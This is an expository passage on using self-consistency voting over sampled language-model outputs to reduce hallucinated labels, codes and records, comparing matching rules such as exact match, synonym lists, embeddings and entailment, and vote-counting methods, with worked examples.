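# Voting across sampled language-model answers to reduce fabricated labels, links and records

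## How sampling and voting work, and which errors they are meant to remove

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and normally picks each piece with some randomness, so asking the same question five times may produce three different answers. In self-consistency, the user draws several answers to one input and keeps whatever they most agree on. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2022 for arithmetic and common-sense questions. It has since spread to tasks whose output goes into a program or a database, where an error may do harm before anyone reads the output.

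Such tasks are called structured prediction because the output must have a fixed form. The output may be a label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to file a customer's email under refund, complaint, question or praise. The output may also be a list, such as all the medicines in a doctor's note. It may be a link from a phrase to a database entry, as when "WBC" appears in a hospital record and a model has to supply the identifier for a white blood cell count in SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms. Or it may be a record with fields to fill, as when a model extracts a medicine, a dose and a frequency from "aspirin 75 mg daily".

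### What can be wrong with a structured output

*HAD* (2025) defines a hallucination as output that appears credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the context. For structured outputs, a more specific description of the error is useful because different errors need different remedies.

Models sometimes output identifiers or labels that do not exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT. When the models could not look anything up, between 18% and 54% of the identifiers they wrote broke the catalogue's formatting rules, so no past or future edition could contain them. The error was usually in the last digit, a checksum that depends on the digits before it. Short laboratory abbreviations such as MCV and RDW were among the phrases most likely to lead to an invented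 identifier. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), models had to sort the steps of a chemical procedure into 16 event types. A model made up a seventeenth type for the word "dispersed", which should have marked an "Add" event.

Other outputs are real but wrong, such as a real code for the wrong disease or a permitted label on the wrong email. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models by having them choose from search results from a catalogue of medical codes. Most of the models produced almost no invented codes. Yet only ten of the 33 scored above 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous answers, so most of the remaining errors must have been valid codes wrongly chosen or left out. The same pattern appears in entity recognition, the task of marking names in a text and giving each a type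 such as person or place. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) sorted the errors of a Llama model fine-tuned for the task. None involved a type outside the permitted set or a name absent from the text, while 38.2% were names with the wrong type.

Finally, a model may add an item that the input does not support. The chemistry models added steps that such procedures usually include but that the text did not state and the human annotators had deliberately left out. In medical billing, *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that models assigned codes for conditions a doctor only suspected, although outpatient rules allow codes only for confirmed diagnoses. The paper treats over-coding as less harmful than missing a code, because a human coder can delete an extra entry more easily than notice a missing one. This is reasonable for hospitals with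 human coders, but less so where the output goes straight into a database.

Voting is hardly needed to catch nonexistent identifiers, because a program can look each one up and reject those it fails to find. Constrained decoding can also prevent many of them by blocking, at every step, any continuation that would break a given format, as Roitman explains. Neither method can detect a real code that is the wrong one, or a well-formed item that has no basis in the text. Voting is most useful against these errors, but it assumes that the model's wrong answers will vary across samples while its correct answer stays the same.

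### Where the variation comes from

Before writing each token (a word or a fragment of one), a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding it always takes the token with the highest score, so that repeating the request gains little. Under sampling it draws the token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours high scores. With *u* for a token's score and *T* for the temperature, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the probability of a token *y* as

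$$\Pr(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model picks the favourite 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. A small difference at one token can send everything after it down another path, which is why whole answers vary as much as they do.

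Voting has little effect when the sampling temperature is too low, because the samples are nearly identical. Setting it too high lowers the average quality of the samples, as Xiao and Zhu note. Many experiments use a temperature of about 0.7, more out of custom than because evidence supports that value.

### The method of 2022

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from an existing technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Earlier work had taken the single greedy output. Wang and colleagues changed what came after the prompt:

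1. They sampled many outputs for the same question, 40 in the main experiments, each with its own reasoning and its own answer.
2. They threw the reasoning away. For arithmetic, a short program took the first number after the words "The answer is" and ignored the rest.
3. They returned the answer that occurred most often.

In symbols, if *m* samples give the answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method returns

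$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for *a*, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes.

One of the paper's own questions shows how this works. Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The greedy output was 40, which forgets the last 15 miles. The right answer is 25. Now imagine ten samples with these (invented) results:

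| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| 25 (correct) | 4 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 45 | 1 |
| 35 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 |

The vote selects the right answer even though six of the ten samples are wrong. The paper's formula describes a plurality vote, in which the most frequent answer wins even with fewer than half the votes. The paper calls this a majority vote, and that name is still used. The winner's agreement, the share of samples that support it, is 0.4 here.

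When a model is wrong more often than right, voting can remove its errors only if they are scattered across different answers. Xiao and Zhu give the usual reason to expect this, which is that many lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. In forty samples, the correct answer will get about sixteen votes and each wrong one about four. But voting only selects the model's most frequent answer and adds no outside information, so if the whole 60% falls on a single wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

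Discarding the reasoning also has a drawback, because the vote is evidence only for the final answer and not for anything else in the output. In another of the paper's examples, the model was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US town of that name. One sampled output correctly answered "no" but based that answer on slightly inaccurate population figures.

The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 56.5% of them with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 improved from 60.1% to 78.0%. The much smaller UL2 model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, as one would expect if it seldom produced the correct answer in any sample. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the output's length-adjusted probability. This gave PaLM 74.1%, no better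 than plain counting, because the model assigned nearly all of its outputs about the same probability. They also found that accuracy was higher when more samples agreed, so a narrow win could be used as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

The paper also includes some structured prediction, though not under that name. On e-SNLI, where a model labels the logical relation between two sentences, writing out the reasoning lowered PaLM's accuracy from 85.8% to 81.0%, and voting over the sampled outputs raised it to 88.4%.

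These figures are out of date. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, drew up to 20 samples from Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, accuracy rose by 0.4 points, or one question in 250. On a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, the larger model went from 98% to 99.6%, at about fifteen times the cost. The study is small and used a second model, rather than a count, to choose the winning answer, so it is not a clean test of the 2022 rule. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did use a plain vote, over five samples, on the American law-school admission test, and also found little gain. On a test of 77 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve, and Claude Opus 4 gained two questions. The few errors these models made were identical in all five samples.

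Voting can still improve accuracy when models make more errors than they did in these two studies, which used tests that the models had nearly mastered. The small models in the law-school study were unanimous on only 35% to 45% of questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points on a larger set of 1,037. For one model with seven billion parameters, the vote corrected 98 answers that the first sample had got wrong but lost 58 that it had got right. The benefit depends on how often a model errs on the task at hand and whether its errors vary. A model that has mastered school mathematics may still be quite unreliable at writing SNOMED CT identifiers from memory.

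### The steps that a structured task needs

The original method counted votes with the exact-match test *a*ᵢ = *a*, which worked because its answers were numbers, options or yes/no. Wang and colleagues noted that the method needed a fixed set of answers, and that extending it to free text would require a good measure of whether two outputs agree. *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on reasoning methods, counted identical strings for short answers with a set format. This was useless for open-ended finance questions, because no two answers had the same wording, so it used another model to identify the most common answer.

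Lists, links and records lie between these extremes. They have a form that a program can read, but the same content can appear in several guises. The procedure therefore grows to five steps:

1. Sample: draw several outputs for the same input, at a temperature above zero.
2. Parse: read each output into its parts, and reject any that lack the required form or contain something outside the permitted set.
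3. Match: decide which answers, or which parts of answers, count as the same. The test that decides this is the matching rule.
4. Merge: turn the matched samples into one output. The procedure for this is the merging rule.
5. Accept or abstain: return the result if its agreement reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise return nothing or pass the case to a person.

Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) describe the closest published method in *Structured Self-Consistency*. They had models write plans and goals for a simulated household, drawing five samples at a temperature of 0.7. A function then converted each output *y* into a standard form Φ(*y*), which was the same for {a, b} and {b, a}. It marked an output as invalid if, for example, a bracket was missing or the plan used an action that the simulator did not offer. The vote used the 2022 formula with Φ(*y*ᵢ) in place of *a*ᵢ, and the method returned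 one of the samples with the winning form. In their illustration, a sample with broken formatting is removed before the count, and a sample that sets a device to "off" instead of "on" is outvoted. The paper's claimed gains do not match its own table of results, so it is more useful as a description of the steps than as evidence that they work.

Merging is harder than this recipe suggests. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), who turned written descriptions into flowcharts and similar diagrams in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, object that self-consistency assumes a capable model will produce the correct answer more often than any other. When an output has many parts, a capable model may produce only partly correct answers. For example, if a record has ten fields, and each is correct in 90% of samples independently of the rest, only about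 35% of samples are fully correct. With thirty such fields the share is about 4%, so a handful of samples may well contain no fully correct record. The merging rule can be either whole-answer selection, which returns one sample unchanged, or element-wise voting, which votes on each field or item separately and may produce a record that no sample contained.

The 2022 formula and that of Xu and colleagues both omit the last step and return the leading answer however weak its support. This may not matter much for an email label, but it does for a diagnosis code, and a threshold lets the system decline to answer. Where to set the threshold depends partly on which samples are counted. If six out of ten samples fail to parse and three of the remaining four agree, the winner has the support of 75% of the valid samples but only 30% of those drawn. Comparing the lower figure with the threshold is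 more cautious, since six unreadable answers in ten are already some reason for doubt.

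## Deciding when two differently worded answers are the same

Suppose a model reads a paper about a reinforced plastic and has to name the filler, the powder the researchers mixed into the polymer. The correct answer is silica. Ten samples give "silica" twice, "silicon dioxide" twice, "SiO2" once, "silicon carbide" three times and "alumina" twice. Silica, silicon dioxide and SiO2 are the same compound, so five samples are correct. The rule for matching answers determines whether the vote returns that compound.

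| Matching rule | Votes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | silicon carbide 3, silica 2, silicon dioxide 2, alumina 2, SiO2 1 | silicon carbide |
| Synonym list | silica under its three names 5, silicon carbide 3, alumina 2 | silica |
| Loose string similarity | silicon dioxide and silicon carbide together 5, silica 2, alumina 2, SiO2 1 | silicon carbide |

Exact matching splits the correct answer's votes among its three names. This favours answers that usually go by a single name, such as silicon carbide.

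Matching by loose string similarity can cause the opposite error, pooling different answers. "Silicon dioxide" and "silicon carbide" are both fifteen characters long, including the space, and differ in only four, so a character comparison rates them 73% alike. "Silica" and "silicon dioxide" are only 33% alike. A cut-off of 70% therefore groups two different materials and keeps the real synonyms apart. If the program then returns the most common wording in the largest group, the output is silicon carbide with five votes. This is worse than the same output under exact match, because agreement has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.4 no longer blocks the error.

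Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, calculated how much the grouping of wrong answers can affect a vote. Their example draws nine answers at random from 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them correct and identical. The correct answer wins 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. The paper also proves that merging two groups of wrong answers can never help the correct answer, and that splitting a group of wrong answers can never hurt it. The calculation concerns wrong answers that really agree, but a matching rule that merges different wrong answers by mistake has the same effect on the count. The strictest rule is not necessarily the safest, because the proof assumes that all the correct answers are already in one group, and a strict rule may well split that group.

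### Comparing characters, names and numbers

The strictest rule in common use is exact match after normalisation, which converts every answer to a standard form. A program may replace the subscript in "SiO₂" with an ordinary 2, trim spaces, ignore capitals, drop punctuation and convert 0.075 g to 75 mg. This takes almost no compute, and each answer falls into exactly one group because it has only one standard form. The usual error is to count synonyms as different answers. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) points out this weakness in the 2022 method. Careless normalisation can also group different answers together. Ignoring capitals turns Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide) into the same string, and deleting punctuation turns 1.5 into 15.

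How answers are extracted and compared can matter more than the number of samples. Gui and colleagues took a small model's stored outputs on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and processed the same outputs in two ways before a nine-sample vote. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The vote was right 54.92% of the time when a mathematical checker parsed each output, but only 37.36% of the time when a simpler rule kept just the last boxed expression. The simpler rule left 36.5% of the outputs without a usable answer, so the difference reflects failures to read answers as well as to match them.

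The treatment of unreadable outputs had an even larger effect in the same study. They can count as missing votes or as votes for one shared wrong answer. Where such outputs were rare, the choice changed accuracy by at most 0.30 points. In a collection of outputs from older models, 22.64% were invalid, and the choice changed accuracy by up to 49.11 points. A programmer can mistakenly count failures as votes for the same answer by, for example, storing every failed parse as an empty string, since all empty strings match.

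Matching synonyms requires outside knowledge, which a list or database can supply. The program replaces each answer with an identifier from the list, and two answers match if their identifiers are the same. The lookup takes little compute, but somebody has to build and maintain the list. A missing entry splits votes. If the list lacks "SiO2", silica drops from five votes to four, which would still win here but not in a closer contest. An ambiguous entry can combine votes for different answers. "MS" in a medical record may stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, so a list that always maps it to the same one will sometimes add votes to the wrong disease. When the task is to output a database identifier, the samples are already identifiers and the program only has to check whether they are equal.

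For measurements, the natural rule is a tolerance. Two numbers *a* and *b* match if

$$|a-b| \le r \cdot \max(|a|,|b|)$$

where *r* is the permitted relative difference, such as 0.05 for 5%. This is as cheap as exact match and absorbs rounding, provided that the program has converted the units first. Its typical error is to merge values that are close but distinct. Low-dose aspirin comes in 75 mg tablets in some countries and 81 mg tablets in others, and a tolerance of 10% would treat the two as one dose. Nor should a program apply a tolerance to everything that consists of digits. The years 1998 and 1999 differ by about 0.05%, and two SNOMED CT identifiers may be numerically close without having anything to do with each other.

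A task-specific rule, where one is possible, avoids most of these problems. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, pooled votes from several models. They counted multiple-choice answers as the same if they gave the same option, and mathematical answers as the same if they were equivalent. They restricted their experiments to tasks where a program could decide this. A program can also compare many structured fields, including dates, doses, permitted labels and identifiers. The remaining fields are mostly names and short descriptions in free wording.

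### Comparing words

A simple way to compare free wording is to count shared words. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, did this without forming groups at all. They drew five versions of each sentence in a news summary and kept the one whose words occurred most often across the versions. If sample *i* has *m*ᵢ words and its *j*-th word is *w*ᵢⱼ, its score is

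$$\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(w_{ij}\in s_k)$$

The inner sum counts the samples *s*ₖ that contain the word, and the outer sum averages this count over the words of sample *i*. The calculation takes negligible time, but the result depends on how the program splits text into sentences and words.

The score works badly on the fillers. "Silicon" occurs in five of the ten samples and "carbide" in three, so silicon carbide scores 4. Silicon dioxide scores 3.5, silica and alumina score 2 each, and SiO2 scores 1. Silicon carbide, the wrong material, scores highest because it shares a word with silicon dioxide, the right one, while "silica" and "SiO2" share no word with "silicon dioxide" even though they mean the same thing. Malon and Zhu designed the score for whole sentences, in which each detail is one word among many, so a two-word name gives it very little to compare.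 In their human evaluation of summaries by Llama 2, raters found no error in 74.7% of the sentences chosen with the score on one news collection, against 69.0% for beam search, a standard way of generating text. On the other collection the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model, called an encoder, computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings **v** and **w** is their cosine similarity,

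$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Two answers match if the value exceeds a cut-off. Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, used the rule to extract themes from an interview with an art therapist. They ran each model six times, turned every theme into 384 numbers, grouped themes whose similarity exceeded 0.70, and kept groups that appeared in at least half the runs. That is a reasonable use, since a researcher may be happy to merge two closely related themes. Closely related materials, drugs and diseases are a different matter.

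An ordinary encoder measures how alike two texts are overall, but a vote depends on whether they give the same answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested this on 1,000 deliberately difficult pairs. They took correct answers to factual questions and had a language model replace only the key fact, for example changing the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. These contradictory pairs had an average similarity of 0.91. The researchers also paired full-sentence answers with bare ones that agreed, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", and the average similarity was only 0.36. Any cut-off low enough to accept a typical agreeing pair would therefore accept a typical contradictory pair too.

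Hoche and colleagues then trained the encoder to judge whether two answers match, giving it the question along with each answer. In the training data, two correct answers to a question were a matching pair, and a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question were a non-matching pair. After training, contradictory pairs scored 0.45 on average, and pairs that gave the same answer as a sentence and as a bare name scored 0.57. The equivalent answers now score higher than the contradictory ones, as they should, though not by much.

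To test this, they used the trained encoder to group 20 sampled answers per question and measured how well disagreement among the groups predicted a wrong answer. They reported AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, so 0.5 is guessing. For a method that uses only the sizes of the groups, AUROC rose from 0.612 with a standard entailment model (described below) to 0.724 with the new encoder. The cut-off mattered about as much. AUROC was 0.656 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 0.751 at 0.7, the strictest value tested. These results are about detecting errors in free-text answers, and a rule that helps there may not raise the accuracy of a vote by a similar amount. But the results suggest that grouping is a weak point in methods that rely on agreement, and that copying a cut-off from another project is unwise.

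Embeddings are fast because the encoder processes each answer once and the comparisons are simple arithmetic. In the same experiments, comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds per question.

### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

One sentence entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. "The filler is quartz" entails "the filler is a mineral", but not the reverse. If each of two answers entails the other, they have the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this into a matching rule:

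1. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim that could entail anything.
2. They gave a pair of answers to DeBERTa, a comparatively small model trained to classify sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction.
3. They swapped the two answers and asked again.
4. They placed the answers in one group only if the result was entailment both times.

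For a record, the equivalent of the first step is to turn the field into a sentence, such as "The filler material is silica", because bare names are unlike the text a general entailment model was trained on.

Kuhn and colleagues wanted the groups in order to measure uncertainty. Their measure, semantic entropy, is low when most of the probability lies on one meaning and high when it is spread over many. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs only the number of samples in each group. With *n*₍c₎ of *m* samples in group *c*, it is

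$$H=-\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{m}\log\frac{n_c}{m}$$

Exact match splits the ten filler samples into five apparent answers, with an entropy of 1.56 (using natural logarithms). The synonym list reduces the entropy to 1.03. Loose string similarity also reduces it, to 1.22, but groups the answers incorrectly. A fall in entropy therefore does not show that a matching rule has improved.

The measure is useful when the grouping is good. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings among ten answers when the model's main answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.790 with semantic entropy and 0.691 with an entropy that ignored meaning. Both papers use the groups to decide which answers to distrust, but the groups can also serve as the candidates in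 a plurality vote.

Checking entailment takes longer than comparing embeddings because the model has to read the answers in pairs. Ten samples form 45 pairs, or 90 checks if each pair is tested in both directions, and twenty form 190 pairs. Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for twenty answers, about thirty times as long as with their encoder. Comparing a new answer with just one member of each existing group saves much of this work, and so does merging identical strings first. For example, the ten filler samples contain only five distinct strings, which form ten pairs.

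The typical error is to treat two answers as different because one gives more detail. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the entailment model gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29. For example, "Charles Darwin" does not entail a sentence that also gives the year of publication. This should be less of a problem for records than for prose, because parsing has already reduced the output to its fields. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) proposes a looser rule that takes the higher of the two entailment scores, so only one answer needs to entail the other. This rule would match the Darwin answers, but it would also match "ceramic" with both "alumina" and "silicon carbide".

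Accuracy also depends on the samples. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets, their rule was right about 93% and 95% of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source text, only 61 of 100 checked decisions were correct. Raising the temperature to get more varied answers may therefore make them harder to group.

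In a study of bridge inspections, *Case study on detecting LLM hallucinations based on self-consistency across multiple responses*, Kobayashi, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) combined sentence embeddings with an entailment model. They concluded that the method may detect both varying notation for technical terms and discrepancies in numbers. Both warnings are useful to an engineer who reviews the answers, but a vote should count answers that differ only in notation as the same and answers with different numbers as different.

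### Asking a language model

The most flexible rule is to ask a language model, given the question, whether two answers name the same thing. The model may know that SiO2 is silica even if no one has compiled a list of synonyms. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer entailed the other, and chose it over DeBERTa for their main experiments because it agreed well with human raters.

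Evidence is mixed on whether language models judge equivalence better than other methods. *SePer* (2025) reports that an entailment model agreed with human decisions on equivalence much better than word matching or language models trained as judges did, and almost as well as GPT-4. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used six scores to compare automatic groupings of answers with a human rater's. A language model, an entailment model and an embedding rule each led on some of the scores. Embeddings did much better in that comparison than on Hoche and colleagues' pairs, probably because those pairs were designed to be near-identical contradictions, which are less common in ordinary samples. Chemical names and medical codes may be more like the designed pairs.

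Cost is a drawback, since each pair may need one or two calls to a large model. *Propaganda AI* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stored earlier decisions to avoid paying for the same comparison twice. Its procedure counts a reply as positive if it contains the word "entailment", so "there is no entailment" would also count as positive. Restricting the reply to "yes" or "no" and rejecting everything else is safer.

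*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) found that a prompted model's judgements can also change with the order in which the answers are presented. Its experiments included asking a model to pick the most consistent answer from the whole set. When a model compares two answers, the remedy is to ask twice, swapping the answers the second time, and accept a match only if both replies are positive.

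A language model can also draw distinctions that the task does not need. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Whether the two answers are the same depends on whether the user wanted a day or a year, so the prompt should state the level of detail that the field requires.

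### When pairwise matches do not form groups

Most of these rules compare two answers at a time, but voting requires sorting the answers into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, then A should match C. Exact match and identifiers guarantee this, unlike tolerances, similarity cut-offs and model judgements.

Suppose five samples give a particle size of 9.6, 9.6, 10.0, 10.4 and 10.4 micrometres, and the tolerance is 5%. The value 10.0 matches both 9.6 and 10.4, but those two differ by 7.7% and do not match each other. The result of the vote therefore depends on how the program groups the values.

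- It may join everything that a chain of matches connects. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) groups answers in this way, after an entailment test on each pair. Here all five samples form one group, and the agreement is 100%.
- It may compare each new answer with the first member of each group, as Kuhn and colleagues do. If 9.6 comes first, it takes in 10.0 and wins by three votes to two. If 10.4 comes first, that value wins by three to two. If 10.0 comes first, the result is unanimous.
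- It may require a new member to match every existing member. That prevents 9.6 and 10.4 from ending up together, but 10.0 still has to go to one side or the other, and it decides the vote.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may depend on the order of comparison, but report no noticeable problem in practice. That is plausible for trivia answers, which tend to be either clearly the same or clearly different, but measurements and technical terms produce more borderline cases. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which groups answers based on the whole pattern of matches, to remove the errors of individual judgements. A simpler precaution is to shuffle the samples and group them again. If the winner changes, the vote was not decisive and the case is a good candidate for abstention.

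Rounding to fixed intervals sorts numbers into clear groups, but the boundaries are arbitrary. With rounding to whole numbers, 2.6 and 3.4 count as the same answer, while 2.4 and 2.6 count as different answers even though they are closer together.

Parent and child categories cause the same trouble with answers in words. Quartz and fumed silica are both forms of silica, but quartz is not fumed silica. If "silica" matches both, the program will group two different products together. If it matches neither, a model that consistently identifies the compound but varies in how precisely it names the form will appear to be guessing. If the database field records only the compound, the program should convert every answer to that level before counting. If the field records the exact form, a "quartz" answer can count as support for "silica", but a "silica" answer should not count as support for "quartz".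 With four votes for quartz, three for fumed silica and three for silica, all ten samples then support the compound, but only four support the most popular form.

Nearly identical strings can also be different answers. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation whose name differs by one letter. For gene variants, chemical formulas, model numbers and codes, any difference in characters should count as a different answer, whatever the similarity score, unless a list confirms that the two are synonyms.

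### Testing a rule on labelled pairs

A matching rule is a classifier, so its users can test it on pairs of answers that someone who knows the subject has marked as the same or different while looking at the input. The pairs should come from the model, task and temperature that the system will use, because Kuhn and colleagues' rule was much less accurate on unusual samples. The test set should exclude identical strings, because every rule matches them correctly and they inflate the score.

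Random pairs are also too easy, as most are plainly different. The constructions of Hoche and colleagues suggest adding the shortest and longest correct answers to the same input, which expose splitting, and a correct answer paired with a similar wrong one, which exposes pooling. Their training results support the emphasis on hard cases. An encoder trained with wrong answers to the same question reached an AUROC of 0.759, against 0.705 for one trained with answers to unrelated questions. Pairs of wrong answers to the same input also need labels, because correctness labels alone don't show whether both answers make the same mistake.

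Overall accuracy on the pairs is a poor guide. The ten filler samples form 45 pairs, of which 14 name the same material and 31 name different ones. Identical strings are included here to show the full count:

| Rule | Same-material pairs matched (of 14) | Different-material pairs wrongly matched (of 31) | Correct decisions | Output of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 6 | 0 | 82% | silicon carbide |
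| Loose string similarity | 6 | 6 | 69% | silicon carbide |
| Synonym list | 14 | 0 | 100% | silica |

Exact match decides 82% of the pairs correctly but still returns the wrong material. An evaluation should therefore measure separately the share of true matches that the rule misses and the share of different pairs that it joins. Which rate to keep lower depends on the use. A missed match tends to lower agreement and send more cases to a person, while a false match can make a wrong answer look well supported by the vote. False matches are usually more dangerous when the output goes straight into a database.

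If the rule has a cut-off, its users should choose the cut-off on some of the inputs and measure the error rates on the others. All pairs from one input should go into the same part, or the test will contain wordings that influenced the choice. Users can then rerun the vote on stored samples under each candidate rule and compare the outputs with known answers. This shows how often a different rule would have changed the result, which the pair test measures only indirectly. Gui and colleagues recommend reporting the processing rule with any accuracy figure, because their own figures changed so much with the rule. Their experiments covered mathematics, reasoning and knowledge questions but no structured outputs, so there is still little direct evidence of how large the effect is for records and database links.

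## Merging labels, numbers and lists by counting votes

Once a matching rule has grouped the samples, the simplest way to merge them is to count votes. The counting rule depends on the form of the answer, so a field that holds one city needs a different rule from a field that holds a surface area or a list of neighbouring countries.

### One label

For a single label, the usual choice is the plurality vote. Albert-Roulhac (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models*, gives a real count. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered 20 times in which city a Romanian called Nicolae Martinescu died:

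| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| Bucharest (correct) | 6 |
| None | 5 |
| Paris | 4 |
| Târgu Jiu, Rome, Cluj-Napoca, Timișoara, Buiucani | 1 each |

Bucharest wins with an agreement of only 0.3. One sample described Martinescu as a twentieth-century historian and another as a nineteenth-century writer, and each based the city on that description. If one Bucharest vote had gone to "None", the output would have been "None".

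The prompt included an instruction to write "None" if there was no answer, for example because the person was still alive. This gives "None" an advantage in the count, because the 15 samples that named a city were split between seven cities, while the other five all had the same answer, "None". If two of the Bucharest votes had gone to Rome, "None" would have won by five votes to four, even though most of the 20 samples named a city. It is safer to check first whether most samples name any city, and only then count the votes for each one.

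Ties are common when there are few samples. *UVLM* (Perez and Fusco, 2026) describes a tool that asks image-reading models each question about a photograph twice by default, so every disagreement is a tie. The tool reports a consensus only if agreement exceeds 0.5, so it flags every tie. A program that returns whichever tied answer it counted first gives no warning, and its result depends on the order of the samples. It is better to draw another sample or pass the case to a person.

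### Ranked ballots

A plurality vote uses only the first choice of each sample. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had models rank several answers from most to least likely, and tried three ways of counting the ballots:

- Instant-runoff voting removes the answer with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice, until one answer has more than half.
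- The Borda count gives an answer *m* points for first place among *m* candidates, *m* − 1 for second place and so on down to 1.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and averages over the ballots.

The paper illustrates instant-runoff voting with eight ballots. Three rank the answers a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, a, b. Applying the other rules to the same ballots gives a different winner:

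| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 3 | 2 | 3 | tie |
| Instant-runoff, after removing b | 3 | – | 5 | c |
| Borda count | 17 | 15 | 16 | a |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.646 | 0.563 | 0.625 | a |

Ranking breaks the tie, but the choice of rule decides in whose favour.

With eight samples per question, the best of the three rules beat plurality voting by 2.9 to 5.0 points on average over six question sets, for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two or three billion parameters. Some of this gain may come from the prompt rather than the voting rule, because the worked examples for ranking also led the model to weigh the alternatives. Remaining ties went to the answer with the highest total log-probability, which favours short answers because every extra token lowers the total.

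Ranked ballots work well when the label comes from a short list of options. If the model can word the label freely, samples may rank different candidates, so the program needs a rule for candidates missing from a ballot.

### Numbers

Numbers can be averaged as well as counted. Suppose five samples give the area of Heimaey, an Icelandic island, as 13.4, 13.4, 13.5, 14 and 134 square kilometres. The true area is 13.4. The mean of the samples is 37.7 because one has a misplaced decimal point. The median, or middle value, is 13.5, and the plurality vote gives 13.4.

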